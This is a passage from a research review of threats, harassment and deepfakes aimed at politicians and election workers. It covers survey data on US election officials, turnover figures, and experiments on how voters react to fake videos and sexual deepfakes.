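| 159 Argentine legislators | Someone spread sexual images of them in the past year | 0.6% | Bergia and Weinberg |
| 115 current and former MPs worldwide | Someone spread sexual images of them during their career | 3.5% | Bergia and Weinberg |

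The IPU's question covered both real and fake images, so the last two rows aren't figures for deepfakes alone. They suggest that few of the politicians who answered knew of any sexual image of themselves in circulation. The Argentine figure represents a single person. In Malaysia the share was 8 percent, so the risk may differ widely between countries.

Other surveys cover AI but not politicians' own experiences of it. The Brennan Center asked American election officials whether AI worried them. The Electoral Commission surveyed voters, and about one in ten reported seeing deepfake material during the 2026 campaign. However, Lowther notes that the Commission's own pilot study found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread. Voters can also be wrong about whether a clip is a deepfake.

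A politician can't report a fake that circulates only in a private group she has never heard of, and most people can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an abusive email. Surveys could measure fake images and audio better by asking separately about sexual fakes, violent fakes and cloned voices that respondents have seen or heard. But even a perfect questionnaire sent to every politician would mostly collect guesses about how much written abuse came from AI.

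## Threats against election officials and workers

Surveys of election staff, like surveys of politicians, don't measure abuse made with AI. The Brennan Center asks local election officials in the United States about threats every year, and most of them say they worry about AI. However, most documented attacks on election staff used older methods.

### What American officials report

For its 2026 survey, the Brennan Center emailed 8,760 local election officials and received responses from 834, just under 10 percent, between 27 January and 26 February. It weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction to represent officials across the country, and reports a margin of error of three percentage points. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that officials who had faced threats were more likely to respond.

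Of those who responded to the 2026 survey, 32 percent had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38 percent in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025). Chance alone would rarely produce a six-point drop between samples of this size, but the job hasn't necessarily become safer. The 2025 survey took place about six months after a presidential election, when memories of it were fresher. Some of the worst-affected officials may also have quit before the 2026 survey, which would lower the figure even if harassment hadn't declined.

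The true level of threats against election officials is uncertain. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a report by the political reform group Issue One, cites a 2024 survey of election officials in which about 30 percent had received threats and about 60 percent had experienced harassment. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 14 percent reported threats.

The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 65 percent of those 14 percent, or about 9 percent of all the officials, had been threatened in person, most commonly at the office. According to the Brennan Center's 2025 figures, cited in *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (Gomen, Karusala and colleagues, 2026), 59 percent of the affected officials received threats by phone, 39 percent through social media and 30 percent by email.

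Threatening an official in person doesn't require AI, though a fake seen online might have prompted the visit. A chatbot could have written some of the threatening emails and posts, but the 2025 survey can't show how many. Police records can't show this either, because nearly two in five threats in the survey were not reported to law enforcement.

Concern about AI is far more common than any of these experiences. In 2026, 63 percent of officials were concerned that it would make their job "more difficult or dangerous". That wording covers officials who expect to spend time correcting AI-written false claims about polling hours as well as those who fear voice cloning. Only 23 percent were concerned about being assaulted at home or at work, so much of the concern about AI is probably about difficulty rather than danger. A larger share, 74 percent, had the same concern about false information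 online, whether or not AI produced it.

### Why poll workers are more exposed

The Brennan Center surveys officials, so its figures leave out the poll workers whom voters meet. Poll workers typically get a flat payment for several days' work, according to Gomen and colleagues. More than half of those who worked in the 2024 election were over 61, and nearly 30 percent were over 71. Poll workers have no press office and usually no following through which to answer a smear, and they often live among the voters who have heard it.

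Officials in small places aren't much better off. Of the 12 local officials whom Gomen and colleagues interviewed, four worked in offices with a staff of one or two. One of them worked in a county with no IT department and came closest to filling that role. If a fake video of a colleague appeared the night before an election, these offices would have nobody to examine it.

Accusers also point to problems with election equipment. Poll workers use it once or twice a year, and some of it is badly designed. One official recalled poll workers who thought they had closed the polls but had only switched off the machine, because the two buttons were next to each other. In Antrim County, Michigan, human error and poorly designed software produced a wrong vote count in 2020, which became central to conspiracy theories about the election.

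Gomen and colleagues describe a cycle in which mistakes lead to false claims, the claims lead to threats, and the threats make staff quit, causing shortages that result in more mistakes. Their evidence comes from 50 officials who volunteered for interviews or a survey, so it is more useful for explaining how these steps connect than for estimating how often they happen. AI could make the cycle worse by letting someone turn a real but harmless error into convincing fake footage of fraud.

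### Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss

The best-known attack on election workers used real footage. Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counted ballots in Atlanta in the 2020 presidential election. Donald Trump's lawyers, led by Rudy Giuliani, publicised security-camera video of the count and falsely claimed that it showed the two women processing fraudulent ballots from suitcases. The "suitcases" were ordinary ballot containers, and investigators in Georgia cleared both women.

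Moss testified to a congressional committee in 2022 about racist threats and said that strangers had pushed their way into her grandmother's home to make a "citizen's arrest". Freeman left her own home for about two months on the FBI's advice, and Moss gave up her job. A jury later awarded them $148 million in damages for Giuliani's defamation. Issue One mentions the award among efforts to hold people accountable.

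The video was genuine, and the harm came from what powerful people said about it. Trump and his allies already had an enormous audience, which AI can't supply, but they depended on real footage they could misdescribe. With generative AI, an accuser can fabricate a video for a county where no camera recorded anything.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every AI tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing false content, including an image of an invented person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the tools sometimes added real officials without being asked. He didn't name the officials, who may have been national figures rather than county staff.

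Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise AI-made images, even their own, so a voter who asks one whether a picture of a poll worker is real may get the wrong answer. All six chatbots in Ahmed's account, however, consistently refused to endorse false written claims about elections, and Claude rejected the idea that bribing a single worker could rig an election. These tests show what the tools can do, but they are not evidence that anyone has used them against a named worker.

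### The 2026 midterms

Some of the most serious threats before the November 2026 midterms came by post. In October, federal investigators were looking into letters containing unknown substances, according to CBS News' *Feds investigating suspicious letters sent to election officials and congressional offices* (2026). Reuters' *FBI, US Postal Service investigate suspicious mailings to election officials, legislators* (2026) reports that state election officials were among the recipients. On the same day, the FBI (2026) warned in a public notice that threats to election workers can come by phone, email, social media or in person, but it didn't mention AI.

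Bomb threats against schools in the Toledo, Ohio, area forced evacuations and temporarily disrupted voting on election day, according to KOA's *Bomb Threats Reported At Elementary School Polling Stations In Ohio* (2026). *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that voters at one Ohio polling place briefly had to vote outdoors.

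Similar hoax bomb threats hit polling places in five states in 2024. The FBI said many of them appeared to come from Russian email domains (Crawford, 2026, *The Election Threats Trump Won't Talk About*). None of these accounts establishes that AI played a part. A bomb threat can be a single sentence, so a chatbot would save the sender almost no effort.

Reports from election day also can't cover the counting and certification that follow. The accusations against Freeman and Moss came a month after the 2020 election, so election staff may still face threats in the weeks after a quiet polling day.

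AI-made material circulated before the midterms, but the clearest examples didn't target election staff. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) identifies one AI-made video of police watching people vote. The video might have frightened voters, but it contained no accusation against poll workers.

Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026), a fact-checking roundup from the week before the vote, describes fake television reports about the politicians Troy Jackson and Sherrod Brown. A detection tool found AI-generated audio in those reports. The roundup also covers a false story that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had confessed to destroying Trump ballots on the orders of Tom Wolf, the former governor, and Kathy Boockvar, formerly the state's chief election official.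 The story came from a Facebook page that listed itself as a comedian's, then spread without that label. AI could have written the story, but a person could also have written it in a few minutes.

### Cloned voices, swatting and doxxing

People began warning about cloned voices in election offices before the 2024 presidential election. Votebeat (2024), a news outlet that covers election administration, reported concern that AI could disrupt elections by targeting officials. The California Senate published a training exercise about a hypothetical attack of the kind CISA foresaw, in which AI-generated calls jam an election office's phones. Strange pauses and mispronounced street names make the staff suspicious.

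Votebeat and Good Morning America both cite the same real case, an AI-made robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice in January 2024. It told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, so it was an attempt to deceive the public rather than to target election staff. Good Morning America also interviewed an official who had worn a bulletproof vest to work every day since the 2020 election. His fear of physical attack predated cheap voice cloning.

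Election officials have been swatted, but the use of synthetic voices in these incidents is not established. The US Election Assistance Commission's web page *Election Official Security* links to a video about the swatting of a secretary of state, the chief election official in most US states. A caller could use a synthetic voice to hide their own or to sound like a terrified neighbour, but swatters made such calls for years without one. About one in five officials in the Brennan Center's 2025 survey felt not at all prepared to respond to swatting.

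The evidence on doxxing is also about what the tools can do. The test in which Grok found private individuals' home addresses didn't involve election staff, and it can't show whether anyone has used a chatbot to look for their addresses.

### Floods of paperwork

Someone can also overwhelm an election office with requests that look legitimate. The public has a right to see many election records, and a request isn't harassment just because it is inconvenient. But a large number of requests can keep a small office from doing its other work.

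In *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*, Kimball reports results from a 2024 national survey of local officials. Sixty-two percent agreed that unduly burdensome public records requests significantly impeded their work, and 72 percent said that a few requests took up a disproportionate amount of time. One official said staff had been unable to do their normal jobs. The officials judged for themselves what counted as burdensome, and an official with something to hide might consider any request burdensome.

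The surge in public records requests mostly came before chatbots. In North Carolina, requests to the state elections office rose from 229 in 2021 to 330 in 2022, according to PBS's *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina's election system, workers* (2024). ChatGPT was released to the public only at the end of November 2022. Many requests were form letters from statewide or national groups, so campaigners already had an easy way to produce them.

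AI could still make the problem worse by wording every request differently, as it can with abusive messages. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes automated systems flooding federal agencies with requests. That is a warning for election offices, but automated requests needn't involve generative AI, and federal agencies don't run local elections.

It is also hard to tell whether generative AI was used to prepare mass challenges to voters' registrations. Activists in Georgia and other states have used a program called EagleAI for these challenges. Despite its name, the program mainly compares voter rolls with other records rather than generating text. A challenge that looks automated is therefore weak evidence that a language model wrote it.

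### Violence in Kenya and the Philippines

Election staff in some other countries have faced much worse than most American officials. Just over a week before Kenya's general election in August 2017, unknown attackers tortured and killed Chris Msando, who managed the electoral commission's voting technology. In the Philippines in 2007, armed men set fire to a school used as a polling place, killing Nellie Banaag, a teacher on election duty. Public school teachers there had to do election work until a 2016 law made it voluntary.

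Generative AI had nothing to do with either killing, but such violence changes how people read a threat. An official in Nairobi who remembers Msando's killing has more reason to believe an AI-written threat than an official in Ohio does, even though the message costs the same to send to either.

### Who leaves, and why

American election officials are leaving more often than they used to, but the rise began long before generative AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* describes the first study to cover all 50 states. The think tank and two researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 18,644 local officials in 6,290 jurisdictions from 2000 to 2024. They found that turnover had risen steadily for two decades, with only a slight uptick after 2020.

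A 2025 update found a sharper change. Of the officials who ran the 2024 election, 40.9 percent were different from those who ran the 2020 one, compared with about 28 percent for 2004 (Shorman, 2025, *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds*). Turnover was especially high in large jurisdictions (OPB, 2025, *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*). Rachel Orey, who worked on the research, said this was consistent with the burnout, threats and harassment that officials face.

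The rise in turnover among election officials is consistent with threats driving some of them out. But even if threats caused the entire increase since 2004, they would account for only about a third of turnover in 2024. They probably account for less, because much of the increase came before the 2020 election made election officials a target.

Issue One used government websites, election results, news reports and social media to track the turnover of chief election officials in 11 western states. It found that half of the counties had lost at least one between November 2020 and November 2025. About 76 percent of the departures were voluntary, but that figure includes people who retired, fell ill or found a better job, so it doesn't measure how many left because of abuse.

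Turnover among election officials affected 80 percent of the counties where the 2020 presidential race was decided by five points or less, but only 40 percent of those with margins above 50 points. Officials in close counties presumably faced more pressure from people who disputed the result. But western counties with very wide margins are often small and rural, and small counties had lower turnover in any case, so the difference may partly reflect county size.

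Every county in Arizona lost at least one official, but this is hard to compare with the other states because most Arizona counties have two chief election officials, while counties in the other states have one. If each official independently had a 50 percent chance of leaving, 75 percent of two-official counties would lose at least one, compared with 50 percent of one-official counties.

Individual officials' reasons for leaving are also mixed. Leslie Hoffman, the recorder of Yavapai County in Arizona, said increased threats and harassment contributed to her decision to leave in 2022. Lisa Marra left Cochise County after a stand-off with her own board of supervisors, who had illegally asked her to hand over ballots for a hand count. In California, Cathy Darling Allen of Shasta County retired with heart failure and said the job made it hard to reduce stress. Better protection from anonymous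 threats might have helped Hoffman, but it wouldn't have settled Marra's dispute with the board.

The departure counts do not suggest a visible effect of AI. Issue One counted 55 departures in the year after the 2020 election and 53 in the year after the 2024 election, when generative AI was far more widely available. In most of the states, departures peaked in the year after the 2022 midterms. The simpler explanation for that peak is that many county officials' terms end just after a midterm election, although chatbots also became popular at that time.

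Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing?* reports that 14 percent of local officials in the 2024 survey had considered leaving over safety concerns in the past year. Nearly half knew someone who had left partly out of fear. The second figure could overstate how common such departures are, because dozens of officials may know the same well-known colleague who quit.

Evidence that threats hurt recruitment is weak. More than half of the officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey worried that threats, harassment and intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers. In the 2024 survey that Issue One cites, only 22 percent of respondents would encourage their children to work in election administration, down from 41 percent in 2020. Low pay and long hours could also put people off. To find out how much fear matters, researchers would need to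 ask people who turned down the work, including former poll workers who chose not to return.

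## Experiments on how voters react to fakes and threats

Cara Hunter won her Northern Ireland seat by 14 votes after a pornographic video spread among voters, and nobody knows what her margin would have been without it. In experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of a fake by showing it to randomly chosen people, showing something harmless to others, and comparing what the groups think of the politician. In most of these experiments, the fake lowered people's opinion of its target, but the size of the drop depended on the politician and the format. Other experiments have found that the public mostly takes the abuse seriously.

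### Sexual images of an invented politician

The most direct test of sexual deepfakes is a US experiment described in *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, a preprint from November 2025. Researchers showed 1,904 people a mock social media feed with an image of a fictional male or female politician. The image was sexually explicit, private or a control. The researchers pre-registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for an impressive result.

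People who saw the explicit images felt less warmly towards the politician and were less willing to vote for them. They also thought the politician was less trustworthy, less competent and a weaker leader.

The damage was greater for men, which surprised the researchers. One guess is that people have heard so much about sexual fakes of women that they see the woman as a victim, but suspect the man of having taken the picture himself. The bigger loss per image doesn't make men the main victims, because in the audit of the EU's national parliaments, the share of women who appeared on deepfake sites was about 32 times the share of men. Each fake would have to reduce a man's support by about 32 times as much as a woman's before the average male MP lost as much as the average female MP.

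Seeing the images had no detectable effect on participants' own political ambition. This is decent evidence that one fake of a stranger doesn't put the general public off politics, but much weaker evidence about likely candidates. Most people never plan to run for office, so they have little ambition to lose. The most relevant women are those already considering running, like the participants in de Jong and Runderkamp's focus groups, and a general sample contains few of them.

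The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided people equally among the three kinds of image, about 635 saw each kind. Groups of that size are usually large enough to detect a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

### Is video worse than text?

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested a wider range of scandals on 2,085 people. The fakes implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, and Dan used several so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad clip. The fake videos did substantial damage to people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not.

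The videos had the same effect whether they were made with AI or with simpler editing. If that holds more generally, AI mainly makes damaging videos easier to produce rather than more damaging.

Text fared better in an Irish experiment. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (2025), Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with online tools. They then showed 443 people an invented scandal, as text, audio or video, about either Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, or opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald.

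The recordings were better than text at creating false memories. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 percent of people who only read the story claimed to remember the event, compared with 14 percent for audio or video and 25 percent for a better video made with a paid service. The effects on voting intention were much less consistent. Murphy and colleagues report that deepfakes reduced it by up to 20 percent in some cases. Hedrih gives larger reductions for Harris, 23 percent for the paid video and 31 percent for audio alone. The deepfakes had no effect on voting intention for McDonald.

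These figures are imprecise. With two stories and three formats, each group had about 74 people on average, and fewer if the paid video counts as a separate format. That is too few to safely conclude that a voice alone does more damage than a video. The result for McDonald still shows that a technique that hurts one politician may do nothing to another in the same country.

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, also found that people believed deepfakes about as readily as false text or audio. But they measured belief, and a fake can hurt a politician without being more believable. Dan's sample was nearly five times the size of the Irish one, so its result on reputations deserves more weight. However, Dan's politician was fictitious, and readers may find it easy to ignore a written accusation against someone they've never heard of, while one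 about Harris can draw on what they already think of him.

### Damage without belief

A fake can affect people's opinions even if they don't believe it. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 people in Austria one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post had a real video and an accurate caption. The other three falsely claimed that she gave preference to Christian refugees. One of these used the real video with a false caption, another used a crude edit that added her words from other interviews, and the third used a deepfake in which a voice imitator spoke the false message.

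Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four. Yet those who saw it rated von der Leyen's integrity at 3.54 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.06 among those who saw the real video. That is a fairly small effect. A randomly chosen viewer of the real video would rate her higher than a randomly chosen viewer of the deepfake about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Those who saw the crude edit rated her at 3.75, and the difference between that and the deepfake group's rating could easily be chance.

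*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger experiment in the United States and the Netherlands. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults for it in 2021, according to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

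Participants in both countries found the fakes much less believable than real videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly, while people who already disliked them could hardly think less of them. Among the Americans, seeing the video twice lowered opinions further without making the video more believable. The effect had largely faded by the end of the week.

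Part of the explanation may be that people who distrust a video can doubt either the footage or the sincerity of the person in it. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 Americans to write down their thoughts after watching one of three deepfakes of Pelosi. In the plausible one, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. People who distrusted the plausible fake mostly thought Pelosi was being insincere. Only the implausible fakes led many people to doubt the footage as well. So a viewer may reject what a fake claims and still blame the politician for saying it.

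### Why fact-checks helped in one experiment and not in another

Fact-checks had very different results in the two largest experiments on fake videos. In Dan's experiment, reading a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. In the experiment on Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not improve the politicians' reputations. Advance warnings about how to spot false news had almost no effect.

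There are at least three plausible reasons for the difference:

- Dan's participants knew nothing about the politician except what the experiment told them. Once the fact-check had discredited the scandal, they had no other reason to think badly of him. People who watched Pelosi had years of opinions about her, and the video may have stirred up some of the bad ones.
- A fact-check works by changing what people believe. Most viewers already doubted the Pelosi and Buma videos, so whatever was hurting the two politicians, it probably wasn't belief.
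- The corrections may have answered different questions. Petrova describes the ones for Pelosi and Buma as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Showing that a statement is false doesn't necessarily clear the person who seems to have made it, and viewers who think a politician is insincere may take it as proof.

The third explanation seems especially worth testing because fact-checkers could easily act on it. They could begin by saying that the politician never said the words, and spend less time rebutting them. An experiment could compare this kind of correction with one that focuses on rebutting the words, using the same clip once with a real politician and once with an invented one.

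Labels shown with a deepfake video might work better than corrections afterwards. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), people who saw labelled deepfakes of President Joe Biden didn't change their attitudes towards him. But most Americans had firm opinions of Biden by then, so an unlabelled fake might not have changed them either.

Dan's result gives candidates some reason to deny a fake publicly, as Diane Forsythe's party chose to do and Cara Hunter's advised against. But researchers can give the correction to exactly the people who saw the fake, while in a campaign many of those people will miss the denial, and many who hear it will go looking for the fake. Dan's videos also suggested a sex scandal rather than showing a candidate's face on a naked body, an image people can remember even when they are certain it is fake.

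Guilty politicians can use the same denial. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people rated a politician's leadership more highly when the politician falsely dismissed a real video as a deepfake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. An innocent candidate's supporters may therefore readily believe the denial, but they might have believed it anyway.

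### How people judge sexual fakes

Experiments on harm measure what people think of the abuse rather than of the politician. For *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues surveyed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia in November 2024. Each participant saw one full-frontal nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, and knew that it was AI-generated and showed nobody real. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a photograph of the person clothed from social media, used an app to undress them, and posted the result.

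Participants then rated the harm to the victim from 1 to 5. The averages were high in every group:

| Group | Harm from making the image | Harm from sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the image | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Men in the image | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Women answering | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Men answering | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Americans answering | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Britons answering | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Australians answering | 4.19 | 4.22 |

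The gaps are real but small. People thought making the image was almost as harmful as sharing it, which matters because many fakes are never shared. They also rated the harm to women slightly higher than the harm to men, by 0.13 points. That fits the guess that sympathy reduced the damage to women in the American experiment on voting, although such a small difference is unlikely to explain much.

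The victim's race made no difference overall, but American participants saw less harm in making a nude fake of a Black woman (3.78) than of an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). Eaton and colleagues had predicted this, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but they found no comparable difference for sharing the image or among British and Australian participants. If Americans react the same way to fakes of Black women politicians, these women, who already receive some of the worst abuse, may also get less sympathy for it.

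Americans also blamed victims more for the making of the image, with an average rating of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 2.26 in Britain and 2.32 in Australia. One question used to measure blame was whether the victim should have avoided posing for the photograph. That standard is harsh for anyone, and candidates cannot meet it because they can hardly campaign without photographs.

The strangers in these images weren't politicians, and the public may judge politicians differently. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, surveyed 7,231 people in the same three countries using short fictional scenarios. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but their judgements varied with who the target was and how someone used the image. Some people might think a politician has chosen public life and should put up with more, while others might see the attack as worse because it also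 harms democracy.

### Who would report a violent threat

In the week before Britain's 2024 general election, Wood, Shair-Rosenfield and colleagues tested how people react to threats against politicians (*Understanding (gendered) public tolerance of violent threats against politicians*, 2026). They recruited 1,996 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant saw a made-up post on X about immigration by an invented candidate called either Sarah or Simon. Below it was a hostile reply that was either only rude or also contained a veiled threat involving a knife.

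Of those asked, 74 percent of people who saw the threat said they would definitely or probably report it to the platform, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the rude reply. The researchers didn't ask people who thought the reply definitely broke no rules, who made up 1 percent of the group that saw the threat and 23 percent of the group that saw the rude reply. Counting them all as people who wouldn't report it barely changes the gap, with the figures becoming about 73 and 10 percent.

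Wood and colleagues found the same divide when they asked about behaviour in general. Ninety percent of respondents said it was always unacceptable to threaten an MP at their office, but only 37 percent said the same of sending an insulting email. Politicians can expect broad public support when they complain about threats, but may not get it for complaints about insults.

People were more willing to report threats when the target was a woman, although Wood and colleagues had predicted that they would tolerate such threats more readily. Studies they cite from Denmark, Sweden and the United States point the same way, although the Swedish and American effects were very small. These findings seem hard to reconcile with the amount of sexual and violent abuse that women politicians get.

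Wood and colleagues suggest that a small, hostile minority is responsible. They scored participants' agreement with sexist statements from 1 to 5. The least sexist people were more willing to report a threat against Sarah than one against Simon, but the most sexist showed no such preference. Seeing a woman threatened, rather than a man, also seemed to affect people's views of abuse in general. It led the most sexist people to rate abuse of politicians about 0.6 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale, and the least sexist to rate it 0.25 points less acceptable.

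These findings about sexism are tentative because Wood and colleagues explored them only after their original prediction had failed. The estimates for people with very high scores are also uncertain, since only about 2.5 percent of participants scored 4 or above. But in a town with 40,000 adults, that share would be 1,000 people, and very few of them would have to act on their views to fill a councillor's inbox. Average reactions can show that the public disapproves of threats, but they don't describe the few people who send them.

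Saying you would report a threat is also easier than reporting one. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage of abuse during the campaign may have encouraged people to give the socially acceptable answer. The Electoral Commission's survey found that even candidates who are targeted seldom tell the police.

### Invented politicians, single viewings and paid participants

Using an invented politician in an experiment protects real people and gives every participant the same starting point, but the fake then makes up much of what participants know about the politician. The results probably exaggerate the damage a fake would do to a prime minister, but they may be quite realistic for a first-time council candidate whom most voters couldn't name.

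Participants in these experiments are also certain to see the fake, while many voters in a real election may not. If a fake lowers a candidate's support by ten percentage points among people who see it, but only 5 percent of voters do, the candidate loses half a point overall. That wouldn't change most elections, though it would have been more than enough to unseat Hunter.

However, one viewing in a survey may understate the effect of a video that neighbours forward for days with their own comments. The damage to Pelosi and Buma faded within a week, so a candidate attacked months before an election might have time to recover. The video that was falsely said to show Forsythe spread less than a week before polling day, when any damage might not have faded before people voted.

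People on online panels get paid to look at a screen and answer immediately, and some work out what the researchers want. In the Irish experiment, 14 percent guessed that it was about misinformation. Most participants identified the fake story, but a third called a true story fake, so being in a study may have made them more suspicious than they would be at home. Eaton and colleagues had to warn people that they would see a nude image, and those most offended by nudity could decline. Such samples may therefore leave out the people who would punish a politician most severely for a sexual picture.

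All the experiments with a known location took place in wealthy Western democracies. They can't show how voters in Pakistan would react to the fake video of Meena Majeed hugging a male minister, a gesture most Irish or Dutch voters would find unremarkable.

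## Whether harassment keeps people out of office

Harassment may drive politicians out of politics, discourage likely candidates from standing, and lead people who have never thought about standing to rule it out. A finding about one of these groups is a poor guide to the others, because people who have already won an election differ in many ways from people who have never been to a party meeting. There is some evidence for each effect, but it is mixed, and almost none of it concerns abuse made with AI.

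### Targets who leave

The most detailed evidence on departures comes from US state legislatures. Jarman's *Toll of Trolls* uses about 14 million public tweets that tagged 1,247 legislators between 2015 and 2023. Software labelled which tweets were hostile and which were gendered, for example because they mentioned a legislator's looks or used a sexist insult. Jarman then measured the hostility each legislator received in the six months before the candidate registration deadline, and recorded whether they ran for re-election, ran for another office or didn't run.

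Women received nearly twice as much gendered hostility as men, and supportive messages were about a third as common for them. Yet women were less likely than men to leave in response to hostility and tended to run for a different office instead.

This finding depends mostly on the women who ran for a different office, which was only about one in ten of the women's decisions. Nearly 70 percent of all decisions were to seek re-election, and the estimates for those are too imprecise to show whether hostility affects women and men differently. However, Jarman got the same overall result from a simpler model that compared everyone who ran for any office with everyone who left.

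Running for a different office isn't always a sign of resilience either. The women ran for both higher and lower offices, and Jarman suggests that a politician might move to a less visible post to escape abuse. Plans to run could also be a cause of abuse rather than a result of it, because a woman preparing to run for Congress will attract more attention before the deadline, some of it hostile. Jarman adjusted for how often people mentioned each legislator and for past fundraising, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

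Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo (2023), in *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, found a much bleaker result for Italian mayors. They used 12 years of data on attacks, from verbal threats to physical violence, gathered by the Italian NGO Avviso Pubblico. They compared mayors in towns where a woman narrowly beat or lost to a man, because these mayors and their towns are otherwise much alike. The female mayors were about three times as likely as the male mayors to be attacked.

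Among mayors who had been attacked, women were 49 percentage points less likely than men to run for any office at the end of their term. About 55 percent of the men ran again, so the estimate implies that 6 or 7 percent of the women did. Women and men who had not been attacked ran again at similar rates.

That difference is very large, but it is based on 74 mayors, and the margin of error is about 24 points either way. Looking at close elections also helps less here. It makes women and men mayors comparable in general, but the women who were attacked may have faced different attacks, in different kinds of town, from the men who were. Daniele and colleagues advise caution, and in a newer version with 14 years of data they write only of "a possible link" between violence and the shortage of women in politics.

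The American and Italian results could both be right. An attack recorded in an NGO's annual report is likely to be worse than a series of hostile tweets, and a small-town mayor may live a few streets from the attacker. The Italian women were no more likely than the men to resign early and no less likely to run for regional or national office. The whole difference came from women who didn't run for mayor again. Some women in both countries may therefore have been avoiding a particular job, although few of the Italian women sought another one.

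Håkansson's *The Gendered Representational Costs of Violence against Politicians* combines 46 interviews in Sweden with three waves of surveys that drew about 22,000 responses from politicians. Violence, which in this study includes threats and harassment, led women to consider leaving more often than it did men. Sweden is peaceful and has had many women in politics for decades, so Håkansson thinks the gap is unlikely to be larger there than in other countries. But politicians who consider leaving may not leave, and Håkansson notes that the few earlier studies had found women's ambition affected as much as men's or less.

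Håkansson also describes how violence could keep women out of office even when they are willing to stand. In a violent climate, toughness seems more important in a politician. People tend to associate toughness with men, so party recruiters may pass over women who would have accepted the risk. Research that measures only women's own ambition would not detect this.

### Likely candidates who hold back

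If attacks deter women from standing, places with more attacks should have fewer women on the ballot. *Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?* (2026), by Alizade, Ellger and colleagues, tests this with 4,886 party lists from 2,079 German municipalities. It compares police records of political crimes in the year before each local election with the change in women's share of candidates since the previous election.

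The share fell by about 1.7 percentage points in municipalities with at least one political crime, a category that includes vandalised posters. But it didn't fall further where there were more crimes, and it didn't fall in response to attacks on politicians, even severe ones. Attacks should frighten people more than vandalised posters do, so the fall may be chance or may reflect something else about those municipalities.

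German local elections are a good setting for this test. Interviews with party organisers showed that parties struggle to find candidates, and 68 percent of the lists had empty places. A woman who wanted to stand could therefore usually do so, and if fewer women had been willing, the lists should have included fewer women.

However, if attacks put off women and men equally, women's share of candidates stays the same even though fewer people stand. A comparison between towns also misses any woman in a quiet town who decides not to stand after reading about an assault on a politician elsewhere. The German lists are good evidence against a large local effect on women in particular, but much weaker evidence that attacks deter nobody.

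Alizade and colleagues also ran survey experiments with 3,590 Germans in 2022. Everyone read a text about what local politicians do, and a randomly chosen group also read that politicians increasingly become targets of crime and saw a graph of the rise. The warning made women with a strong interest in politics see standing for office as more dangerous, but it did not make them less willing to stand. Men with a strong interest in politics became less willing to get involved in local politics, but not less willing to stand.

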